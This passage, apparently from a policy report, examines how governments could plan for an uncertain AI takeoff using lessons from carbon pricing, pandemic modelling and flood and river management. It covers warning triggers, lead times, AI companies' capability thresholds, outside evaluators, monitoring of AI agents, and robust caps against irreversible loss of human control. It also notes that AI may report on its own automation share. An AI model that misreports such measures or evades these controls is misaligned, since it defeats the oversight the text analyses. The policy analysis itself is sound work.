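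The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then rebuilt the estimate along the lines the National Academies had suggested. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) put the central value at $190. Much of the increase came from the choice of discount rate rather than from climate science. Lowering the rate from 3 to 2 percent would by itself have raised the old estimate from $51 to $121.

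EPA still averaged, but only over three ways of estimating damage, which shared one climate model and one set of economic projections. Their results were so similar that another method of weighting them would have changed the 2020 value by less than 1 percent. The choice of weights therefore hardly mattered, but the estimate could still be wrong. EPA listed many kinds of damage the models left out and thought the total was probably too low.

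President Trump disbanded the group again in 2025. That May, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law plainly required it. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) justified this by saying that the uncertainties "are too great", and listed eight, from population growth to the discount rate. Clark argued that comparing highly uncertain figures with firmer costs misleads the public.

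Clark is right that $190 looks more precise than it is. But a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out climate damage treats it as zero, which is also a strong claim. In the 2010 results, all three models have positive averages at a discount rate of 3 percent, so no set of weights gives zero. At 5 percent, FUND would need about 85 percent of the weight for the combined average to be zero. This administration prefers to count only damage inside the United States, which could bring the figure much closer to zero, but that choice is a judgement about whose losses matter, not about uncertainty.

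In February, EPA (2026) announced the repeal of all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and said this would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. EPA left climate damage out of its analysis, again citing uncertainty. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in August, included climate damage, counted fuel savings more fully, and found that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles would cost society at least $700 billion by 2050. Some states still want their own carbon price. *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope, 2026) reported in October that the Virginia governor's new energy plan refers to one.

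### Did the carbon price change any decisions?

Despite the political fight over the social cost of carbon, evidence from its first years suggests that it decided few rules. Ritz (2014), in *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?*, examined every economically significant federal regulation since 2008. Including the social cost of carbon generally didn't change whether a rule looked better than doing nothing, even for rules aimed at CO2. More than half of the rules set energy standards for products such as dishwashers and electric motors, and nearly all the rules had benefits above their costs anyway.

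The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, later got a similar result when it reviewed 55 Obama-era rules that used the carbon price. Seven would have had costs above their benefits without the carbon price, including two that did even with it. The carbon price accounted for 14 percent of the benefits that agencies reported.

Both reviews compare a finished rule with no rule, so they don't show whether officials would have written a weaker standard if carbon had no price. A higher price would be most likely to matter in setting how strict a standard is. Still, years of work on combining the models had little visible effect on which rules went ahead. Before starting similar work, a government should check whether any plausible weights on the takeoff models would change its policy. In the decision table, some would, because Prepare and Cap are so close.

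The working group was at least right to average the damage that each model predicted rather than the forecasts behind it. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, a World Bank paper by Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues (2012), shows the problem with averaging forecasts. About half of the climate models it discusses predicted more rain over India and half predicted less, so their average showed no change. In Ghana, one model predicted 20 percent more rain by the end of the century and another predicted 30 percent less. An engineer who designed a dam for the average of the two would be planning for a climate that neither model predicted.

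Averaging takeoff forecasts can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a government gives equal weight to the bottleneck and fast models and none to the gradual one. If it averages the forecasts, it may plan for a gradual takeoff and choose Prepare. If it averages the payoffs instead, Cap scores higher, 65 to 62.5.

### Many teams, the same scenarios

Epidemiologists had to combine disagreeing models much faster. In December 2020, academic and government researchers started the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which asked separate teams to model the same scenarios. A typical round had four, which combined two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccination and the presence or absence of a new variant. The organisers pooled the teams' projections within each scenario but did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They therefore averaged over disagreements about how the disease spreads,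 but kept separate projections for futures that depended on what people or the virus would do next.

In autumn 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had to decide whether to recommend vaccinating children aged 5 to 11. Nine teams from the hub projected the epidemic from November to the following March, with and without the vaccinations and with and without a more transmissible variant. In the projections without the variant, vaccinating the children reduced cases across all ages by 7 or 8 percent. The CDC's advisers considered the projections at their meeting on 2 November and voted 14 to 0 to recommend the vaccine.

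The projections probably didn't decide the vote, because the advisers also had a clinical trial in which the vaccine was about 91 percent effective against symptomatic illness in this age group. The teams added an estimate of how much everyone else would benefit, which no trial of that size could measure.

The scenarios were out of date within weeks. Omicron reached the United States by the start of December, and it escaped existing immunity more than the variant scenario had allowed for. Earlier that year, in the spring, six teams had projected that cases would fall sharply by July. Cases did fall, but the Delta variant then caused a large new wave that none of the four scenarios included.

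In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Emily Howerton and colleagues compared the hub's projections with what happened. The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant made their assumptions obsolete. While the assumptions held, the pooled projection was more reliable than any single team's. This is unusually good evidence for pooling models, because the researchers could check nearly 1.8 million projections against real cases, hospital admissions and deaths. But it is only evidence about accuracy, and there is no way to know whether the CDC would have decided differently in the autumn of 2021 without the hub.

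AI forecasters could easily set up something like this. The AI Futures Project, METR and Forethought could all run their models with the same growth in compute and the same date for automated coding, and publish the results side by side. The comparison would show whether their forecasts had differed because of these inputs or because of the models' structure. The exercise would share the hub's main weakness, since a surprise in AI research could make a set of scenarios obsolete as quickly as a new variant did.

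### Robust decision making on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. The states divided its water in 1922, after some unusually wet years, and promised one another more than the river usually carries. In 2010 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the large dams, and the seven states began studying how to balance supply and demand through 2060. RAND analysts used RDM in the study, which came out in December 2012.

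The experts disagreed about the river's future flow. One method assumed that the flow would resemble the record kept since 1906. Another used tree rings, which contain evidence of much longer droughts, and a third combined the two. The fourth used climate models, most of which predicted less water. The analysts kept all four methods and assigned no probabilities to them. The methods produced 1,959 possible sequences of flows. Combining these with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for operating the reservoirs produced 23,508 possible futures.

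The analysts then looked for conditions that would make the system fail. In one kind of failure, Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, dropped below 1,000 feet above sea level. This mostly happened when the river averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long run and had an eight-year stretch averaging less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The long-run figure was close to the average of the previous century, so the first condition was not extreme. The states could therefore agree that Lake Mead was in danger without agreeing about climate change.

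The study tested four packages of measures, drawn from more than 150 proposals by the public and the water agencies. All four made failures less common, but none eliminated the risk. Saving water in cities and on farms was worth starting early in most futures, while some expensive projects, such as large desalination plants, could wait until the river's condition made them necessary.

Very little in the plan changed immediately, because the study didn't commit anyone to a package. Federal and state officials set up working groups on conservation, which reported in 2015. In 2019 the states signed drought plans with larger cuts in water use as Lake Mead fell. The study may have helped, but the lake had been falling for most of two decades by then, and the states might have acted anyway.

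The warning about supply has held up well. From 2000 to 2021 the river averaged a little over 12 million acre-feet a year, far below the 15 million in the study's danger zone. The federal government declared the first official shortage in August 2021, and in July 2022 Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet, its lowest level since engineers filled it in the 1930s. The demand projections have been less accurate. Most showed use of the river growing, but in 2023 the three downstream states took less water than they had for about 40 years, partly because of a wet winter and federal payments to farmers and cities that saved water.

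The states still struggled to act on a danger they all recognised. In June 2022 the Bureau of Reclamation gave them about two months to find cuts of two to four million acre-feet for the next year, and they missed the deadline. The downstream states agreed on smaller cuts in May 2023, after heavy snow eased the crisis and the federal government offered to pay for most of the savings. RDM had helped the states agree on what could go wrong, but it wasn't a way to settle which farmers and cities would give up water.

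The Bureau has since used similar methods to prepare replacements for the current reservoir rules, which expire at the end of 2026. Water agencies and conservation groups can test their own proposals across many possible futures. The Bureau's staff probably found the approach useful, since they returned to it. It is much harder to tell whether the river is better managed as a result, because we can't observe what would have happened if planners had used forecasts alone.

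### Info-gap without a decision

Fewer public uses of info-gap are on record. In *Robust decisions under uncertainty*, Hall presented it as a way to compare flood defences on rivers and in the Thames Estuary. He argued that robustness usually reduces performance, so planners need a method that shows how much they give up. Hall was also the engineer on the committee that advised the British government on adapting to climate change, so the method had an advocate close to decision-makers.

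However, no authority appears to have chosen a flood defence because of an info-gap result. Under the official plan for the Thames Estuary, the government instead prepares several courses of action and switches between them as the sea rises. The info-gap study of Sussex North was an academic comparison of methods, and the local water company does not appear to have changed its plan in response.

After about two decades of published info-gap applications, there is no clear case of a public authority using the method. This is some reason for a government not to make it the main method for takeoff planning, although an authority may have used it privately or taken the idea of a safety margin from it without saying so.

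### Which of these conditions hold for takeoff?

Hallegatte and colleagues interviewed World Bank project leaders and reviewed the methods available to them. They concluded that no method is best in general and that planners should choose one to suit the decision. The next table compares conditions in the three best-documented cases with those in an AI takeoff.

| Condition | Carbon price | COVID-19 hub | Colorado River | AI takeoff |
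|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About a year | Weeks | Almost three years | Unknown, perhaps months |
| Models tested on outcomes | Climate partly, damage hardly | Yes, every week | Partly, on a century of flows | Only before AI automates research |
| Agreed measure of success | No | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Repeated decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early on |
| Rivals who react | Few | Few | Seven states and Mexico | Companies and governments |

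Time is less of an obstacle than it seems. The hub's teams finished a round in weeks because they already had working models and an agreed format. Takeoff modellers have working models but not an agreed format. The Colorado study took almost three years, but much of that went into collecting proposals and getting the states to agree on what to test. A government that started a study of that length now would finish around the end of 2029, a year after Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research, so it would have to start with a rough version and improve it over time.

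The lack of tested models is a bigger problem. The COVID-19 teams learned every week how far off their forecasts had been. Takeoff models are closer to the damage estimates behind the carbon price, which describe a world several degrees warmer than any that economists have observed. Models that share an assumption can also all be wrong in the same way, and most takeoff models share Jones's equation. Hallegatte and colleagues give the example of sea-level projections in 2007, which all misrepresented the movement of ice sheets, so their range was too narrow.

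The hub and the river study benefited greatly from agreement on what counts as success, which was fewer deaths for the hub and water in Lake Mead for the river study. With the carbon price, people disagreed about how much to value later generations and foreigners, so each new administration could change the price by changing those values. Takeoff looks more like the carbon price. Mengesha adds that AI accidents are harder to classify than nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks, so officials may not even agree on whether one has happened. A government can still make progress by reporting several measures separately and letting each party apply its own priorities, as the river study did.

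All three cases also involved repeated decisions, so people could correct their mistakes. The hub replaced its scenarios when a new variant appeared, and the carbon price was updated four times by 2016. Early in takeoff, AI companies and governments will get similar chances with every new model and set of reporting rules, but later they may not. Mengesha points out that nuclear regulators and health authorities learned to coordinate over decades of practice, and that as AI failures become more severe and leave less time to respond, learning from them could become unacceptable or impossible.

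Takeoff differs most from these cases in how rivals react. A virus evolves, but it can't anticipate the CDC's plans and exploit them. An AI company might speed up if it expects a cap, and a foreign government might do the same if it expects the United States to slow down. Uncertainty can also weaken cooperation directly. Mengesha cites experiments in which players together had to contribute enough money to avert a climate disaster. Contributions collapsed when players didn't know the threshold for disaster, even among those who wanted to cooperate.

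The Colorado River is the closest of the three cases in this respect, but its states missed their deadline despite having advantages that AI companies and governments lack. They had shared the river under common rules for a century, they could all read the level of Lake Mead, and a federal agency could threaten to impose cuts if they didn't agree. No authority has that power over AI developers in both the United States and China.

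## Can a plan wait for warning signs if takeoff may be fast?

A government could put off the choice between Prepare and Cap by preparing now and capping AI development only if it sees signs of a fast takeoff. In this approach, called adaptive planning, planners choose a first step, get several later ones ready and decide in advance what they would have to observe before switching. It suits dangers that grow slowly, such as rising seas, but in a fast takeoff the warning might come too late to act on.

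### How London plans for the sea

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, protects the city from storm surges. When Britain's Environment Agency began planning for the barrier's ageing in the early 2000s, nobody knew how far the sea would rise. The best estimates were around a metre by 2100, but an extreme case was 2.7 metres. The agency risked wasting billions of pounds if it built for the extreme case and leaving London exposed if it built for the best estimate.

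The agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the government approved in 2012, therefore contains several options. London could raise its river walls and improve the existing barrier, store floodwater on low-lying land, build a new barrier downstream, or close off the river with a permanent barrage. The planners worked out how much sea-level rise each option could handle and arranged them in sequences, so that when one is no longer enough, another is ready. The early steps are fairly cheap and keep the later ones possible, for example by reserving land. In 2013 the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues turned this approach into a general method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Their diagrams look like underground maps, where the lines are policies and the stations are points where planners can change from one to another.

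The agency monitors ten indicators, including the sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes, and it reviews the plan regularly. After the ten-year review, it moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It expects to choose the long-term option by about 2040 and to have it working by 2070. Allowing thirty years is realistic, because the present barrier began operating in 1982, 29 years after the flood that led to it killed more than 300 people in England.

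The planners can't choose a trigger without assuming how fast the sea will rise. Suppose the defences stop being adequate once the sea has risen 90 centimetres, and replacing them takes 30 years. If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, it will rise 24 centimetres during the work, so the planners have to start at 66 centimetres. If it rises twice as fast, they have to start at 42. A government that sets a trigger for AI also has to assume a speed, and the takeoff models disagree about how fast takeoff will be.

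### How much warning is enough?

Lead time is the time between a trigger firing and the last moment at which the prepared response still works. A trigger is useful only if:

lead time > detection delay + decision delay + execution delay

The trigger fires when the indicator crosses the threshold, whether or not anyone has noticed. Suppose officials need three months to notice, four to decide and three to put a cap into effect, or ten months in total. If the lead time in a fast takeoff is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months, the cap takes effect in time in one sixth of cases. If officials could respond in six months, it would take effect in time in half of them.

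Call this probability q. We can add a policy to the decision table, which is to Prepare, then Cap if the trigger fires. Suppose the trigger goes off by mistake in 20 percent of cases under the bottleneck and gradual models. With bottlenecks, the new policy scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 65 = 85, so its regret is 15. In a gradual takeoff it scores 78, and its regret is 2. In a fast takeoff it scores 65 if the cap comes in time and 35 if it doesn't, for an average of 35 + 30q and a regret of 40 − 30q.

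| q | Payoff in a fast takeoff | Largest regret | Largest regret if a late cap scores 45 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| 1/6 | 40 | 35 | 38.3 |
| 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| 5/6 | 60 | 15 | 31.7 |
| 1 | 65 | 15 | 30 |

Capping now has a largest regret of 35, so under minimax regret, waiting for the trigger is better once q exceeds one sixth, which is a low threshold. But a cap imposed after a warning may achieve less than one imposed today, because companies will already have more dangerous models. If the later cap scores 45 instead of 65, waiting is better only once q exceeds one half.

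A government that averages the models with equal weights needs a slightly higher q to prefer the new policy, because false alarms lower its score under two of the three models. The new policy averages 66 + 10q, which beats Prepare's 68.3 only if q is above 0.23.

### AI's share of AI research

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for abandoning the assumption that there is plenty of time. One is AI completing multiweek software projects by itself, and the other is AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research.

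Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development led by Claude rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. An S-shaped logistic curve that levels off at 100 percent and passes through 1 percent and 26 percent on those dates would reach 50 percent in October. A straight line would reach it in about February 2027. Two points are very little to fit a curve to. Anthropic plans to publish the measure regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), but no newer figure appears to have come out by early December, so Claude may already have passed 50 percent without the public knowing.

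A government that needed six months to respond would struggle with a curve like this. If the trigger fired when AI was leading 50 percent of the work, AI would be leading about 97 percent by the time the cap took effect. To have a cap in place at 50 percent, the government would need a trigger at about 3 percent, when hardly anyone would support a cap.

Anthropic's measure also differs from the one Sarma and colleagues had in mind. They refer to AI research in general and don't define "substantially automated", while Anthropic measures one company, on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. By that definition, the share was 26 percent in August. It was over 90 percent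 if collaboration with people is enough, and zero if only full autonomy counts. Measured by code instead, Claude's share was already more than 80 percent of what Anthropic merged in May. Depending on the definition, the 50 percent trigger was either met months ago or is still far from being met.

To calculate the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. A government that used the index as a trigger would rely on AI to report how much work AI was doing, so it would want people to check a sample of the ratings.

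### Company thresholds as triggers

AI companies already have their own triggers. When a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, the company has to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. Mengesha, writing before Anthropic last revised its policy, credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers and named decision-making bodies. But each company's thresholds apply only to that company, and they mostly cover one hazard at a time.

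The current version of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, includes a threshold for takeoff itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the speed-up is plausibly due to AI and not to more compute or other inputs.

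Whether Anthropic has met these conditions is in dispute. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

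METR then spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

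The range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to tell with confidence whether the company is above or below 2. Detection was also slow, since METR published its view of the July models in November. That delay may be tolerable at today's pace, but at the initial pace in Davidson and Houlden's model, software efficiency would double about seven times during an 11-week investigation.

A threshold based on overall progress is also crossed late, because AI has to speed up researchers by much more than two times before overall progress doubles. Cotra reasons that algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for the total to double, since part of the progress comes from growth in compute. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, because new ideas also get harder to find.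 Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra's calculation assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily, and modellers disagree about that.

Cotra also calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year of this threshold. Planners would then have less than a year to detect the warning signs, decide how to respond and act.

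An earlier trigger could use how much AI speeds up individual researchers, but the evidence would be weaker because people judge their own productivity badly. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey of model use gave little evidence about the level of risk assessed in Anthropic's February report. It also criticised the company for overlooking a substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research. A government that waited for full automation would make the same mistake.

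### Who can see the signals

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can't check it. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a fair concern because evidence that research is accelerating may include the methods that accelerate it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered. One conclusion was that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

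METR had this access because Anthropic invited it. If another company reaches a threshold first and invites nobody, a government may see no signal. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has supported the idea of giving evaluators employee-like access. Sarma and colleagues think laboratories can track automation much better than outsiders who have to infer it from indirect signs. They suggest that the industry agree on common measures, with the government's help if necessary, because a laboratory that is the only one to publish its figures may help its competitors or attract regulation.

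### False alarms and pressure to move the threshold

The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the wet winter of 2013–14, about as often as its operators think it safely can in a year, but only a few times in each of the next few winters. The planners could watch the trend for several years before deciding whether to act, which a government facing a fast takeoff couldn't do.

METR's finding could also turn out to be a false alarm. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, not to messier work. Anthropic may have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make recent progress look faster. But METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation.

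Lowering a threshold gives more warning but causes more false alarms. In the decision table, suppose false alarms rise from 20 to 50 percent under the bottleneck and gradual models. The largest regret under those models is still only 22.5, so under minimax regret waiting still beats capping now once q passes one sixth. Under equal-weight averaging, however, the trigger now beats Prepare only once q passes 0.58. The table also doesn't account for how a false alarm affects the next warning. Mengesha argues that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

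One remedy is to tie a minor response to the early trigger and a major one to the later trigger. An AI share of 10 percent might lead only to monthly reporting and a rehearsal of the emergency procedures. A false alarm would then waste some staff time, but if the alarm was real, the preparation would shorten the delays before a cap. Anthropic monitors its own AI agents in a similar way. Automated checks flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of them reach a person.

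Sarma and colleagues advise against having indicators trigger a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and overtaken benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Sarma and colleagues think people can't specify the right thresholds in advance or foresee the right response, so they recommend using indicators to guide regular assessments.

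Their history is right, but discretion takes time. In the example above, officials needed four of the ten months to decide. Deciding beforehand would have raised q from one sixth to one half. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that stricter controls take effect automatically when a trigger is met, alongside reviews every three or six months. The proposal is untested, and the six-month interval looks risky. A regulator who checked Anthropic's index in February and again in August would have seen it rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent.

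People have a strong incentive to move a threshold as they approach it, and automatic triggers also make that harder. Mengesha describes an earlier Anthropic proposal under which a company could lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without them. This may be sensible for one company, but if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. A government could require a public explanation and a waiting period before anyone relaxes a threshold, while letting them tighten it immediately.

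### Warnings that change what they measure

Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasts help shape the events they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about chips and became a target because manufacturers believed they would fall behind if they missed it. A forecast of fast takeoff could similarly attract money and staff to AI research and make a fast takeoff more likely.

Triggers are more open to manipulation than forecasts, because a company loses something when one fires. If a cap takes effect when AI's share of the work reaches 50 percent, a company could put a person nominally in charge of each project and report the work as collaboration. It could also rush to finish a large training run while the share was still 49 percent. Technical measures can be manipulated too. Pachocki's proposed limits rely partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after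 the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that this measure doesn't depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning, so a company could put more effort there. Several indicators are harder to manipulate than one, especially if outside evaluators can see the work behind them.

A trigger can look mistaken even if it works. If a cap prevents a fast takeoff, critics can point to the slower AI progress and say that there was never any danger. Officials should therefore record why they acted and what they expected to happen without the cap.

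### What has to happen before the warning

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on the timeline. Some, such as building technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI, are worth having whenever advanced AI arrives. Others, such as strict safety requirements in the near term, make sense only on a particular timeline, and a government that adopts them should say which timeline it is assuming.

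Lead time also matters because a measure can wait only if the government could still complete it after the warning. The next table combines the two tests.

| Measure | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators and reporting rules | Now | Officials can't see the trigger without them |
| Legal power to impose a cap, and ways to check compliance | Now | Passing a law could use up the whole lead time |
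| Security against theft and misuse | Before a dangerous capability appears | The danger begins as soon as the model exists |
| Support for research and training | Now, on any timeline | The benefits take years to arrive, and stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Unemployment insurance and retraining | Build now, expand when jobs disappear | Job losses are observable, but the systems take years to set up |
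| The cap itself | Can wait if q is high enough | It costs 25 points compared with Prepare if bottlenecks dominate |

Sarma and colleagues recommend planning security around the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building evaluation capacity too early does much less harm than missing a dangerous capability. Safety research also has to start before warning signs appear, because it takes time to produce results. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research compute for safety, although it counted work that contributed equally to safety and capabilities as capability work.

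On the shortest timelines, many of these preparations would not be ready in time, as Sarma and colleagues admit. A government without evaluators inside the companies or the legal power to impose a cap has a q close to zero. Its largest regret from waiting is about 40, compared with 35 from capping now. But capping now also requires that legal power, so the government has to obtain it before it can follow either policy.

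## Can limits on the pace of AI development be made robust?

A government with the legal power to cap AI development still has to decide what the cap should limit and how tight to make it. Economists have recently designed limits that guarantee the result won't fall below a known level, whatever the truth about certain things the government can't find out. Like maximin and unlike minimax regret, these guarantees concern only the worst payoff. Each guarantee covers some unknowns and takes others as given.

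### Why a cap can be safer than a tax

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a regulator overseeing a company that is developing a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful. Nobody can undo a stage of development once the company has reached it. The company knows at least as much as the regulator about the danger and is more willing to take risks, for example because other people would bear much of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how much risk the company would accept.

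Suppose society would gain 10 points from the next stage of AI development if the technology is safe and lose 30 if it isn't. The government thinks the technology is 60 percent likely to be safe, so going ahead would lose society 6 points on average. The government would need to be at least 75 percent confident that the technology is safe before allowing it. The company would also gain 10 points if the technology is safe, but the government believes the company would lose only 10 if it isn't. On those figures, a 5-point tax on going ahead would make the company wait until it was 75 percent confident too.

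But if the company would really lose only 5 points in a disaster, the same tax makes it wait only until it is 67 percent confident. Suppose the company runs tests, finds nothing wrong, and becomes 70 percent confident. It pays the tax and goes ahead, and society loses 2 points on average. Without the tests, the company would have stopped. Koh and Sanguanmoo call it weak optimism when the company grows more confident as long as no disaster happens, but never confident enough that the regulator would agree with it. They prove that this is the worst case under regulation that isn't robust, and that the losses can be arbitrarily large.

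A cap avoids this. The government forbids the next stage until its own confidence reaches 75 percent, much as a drug company can't start the next phase of a trial until the regulator is satisfied with the last. No other rule gives a better guarantee, and the proof has two steps. First, no rule can guarantee the government more than it would get by steering the technology itself, because the company might have no extra information. Second, a cap set where the government would have stopped always achieves at least that much. If the company reaches the cap, the government gets the outcome it would have chosen. If the company stops earlier, it must have found bad news, and a more cautious government with the same news would have stopped too.

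The cap that provides this guarantee would also have stopped the company if the tests had made it 90 percent confident, even though both sides would then have gained from going ahead. This is because the regulator can't tell well-founded optimism from weak optimism.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds time to the model. People can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which is risky, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. A speed limit now gives the best guarantee. It sets a maximum level of technology for each date and changes as the regulator learns more. A company that goes more slowly than the limit keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives later. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if there are finitely many levels of technology, this is the only robust rule that the regulator would have no reason to rewrite later. This result is useful when companies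 press a government to relax its thresholds. However, the proof assumes that the regulator's values stay the same, and these can change, as the US carbon price did with each new administration.

Some of the other assumptions are also strong. The company must know everything the regulator knows, which might not hold if a rival had reported a dangerous discovery to the government in confidence. The regulator must also be able to enforce the cap.

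The most important assumption for takeoff is that the regulator and the company start with the same probability that the technology is safe. The government in the example forbids the next stage if that probability is 60 percent but has no reason to if it is 80 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a study in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of expert and forecaster opinion on AI's extreme risks differ by a factor of about 100. Their theorem identifies the kind of rule to use on a company whose inner workings the government can't observe, but the government still has to set the level of the cap, and its advisers may disagree about that because they believe different takeoff models.

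### Promising both safety and speed

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) deals with another unknown, the productivity of safety research. In the paper, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, below a ceiling. The regulator also promises that no AI milestone will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't take the lead.

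Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe would occur. Safety research builds up knowledge that cuts the hazard of every later model by the same proportion. In the main scenario, the ceiling on the hazard is 0.049 a month for three companies together, which means a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe in each month at the ceiling. Without any safety research, just operating the last model of the takeoff would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times to bring it down to the ceiling.

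At the productivity that Gan fits to the scenario, a company using all its compute for safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. Takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more. Both promises therefore require:

productivity ≥ 17.2 / (18 + 12) ≈ 0.57 of the fitted value

Below that, no policy can keep both promises, because the company can't produce the knowledge in time even if it does nothing else. A regulator with no lower bound on productivity can't promise any ceiling below 2.82.

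The company also needs compute to develop AI, so 0.57 may not be enough. Gan's solution is to use all compute for safety research for the first 12 months. The company then follows its original development path a year late. Compute doubles every six months, so the company has four times as much at each stage as it would have had, and development needs an eighth of it instead of half. The rest can go to safety research. With this policy, the company can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed and the fitted productivity. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

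The policy reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13 percent, even though customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is small because most of the value comes near the end, when AI is far more capable and companies have much more compute. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate throughout, but a company with no customers might struggle to pay for it.

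Better evidence about how productive safety research is would greatly reduce the value lost by keeping the promises. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the company could spend 7.5 months on safety alone and then give customers 39 percent of its compute. It would lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, but still about half of the value over two years. The risk would again be 8 percent.

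Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the one-year deadline from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The fitted productivity is based on the same example, in which the group guessed that good regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to reduce the risk that much. Gan acknowledges that these numbers are judgements about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

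The regulator in this model also knows how long takeoff will last. When Gan repeats the main results with a 36-month takeoff, all but one of the policy comparisons keep their direction, but the regulator still knows the length. The next table repeats the division above for other takeoff lengths and deadlines, assuming the last model is just as dangerous in each case.

| Takeoff at full speed | Productivity needed with 6 months' delay | With 12 months' delay |
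|---|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 1.91 | 1.15 |
| 9 months | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| 18 months | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 36 months | 0.41 | 0.36 |

A number above 1 means that nobody could keep both promises, even at the fitted productivity. A regulator who planned for an 18-month takeoff and got a three-month one would have to break one of the promises. A guarantee that held across conflicting takeoff models would therefore need lower bounds on both productivity and the length of takeoff, and forecasters don't agree on either bound.

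Early safety research must also still work on later models. If half of its protection is lost by the end of takeoff, the policy of learning first needs productivity above the fitted value. Keeping the hazard within the ceiling also doesn't make the risk low by itself, because a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

### Four ways to slow down

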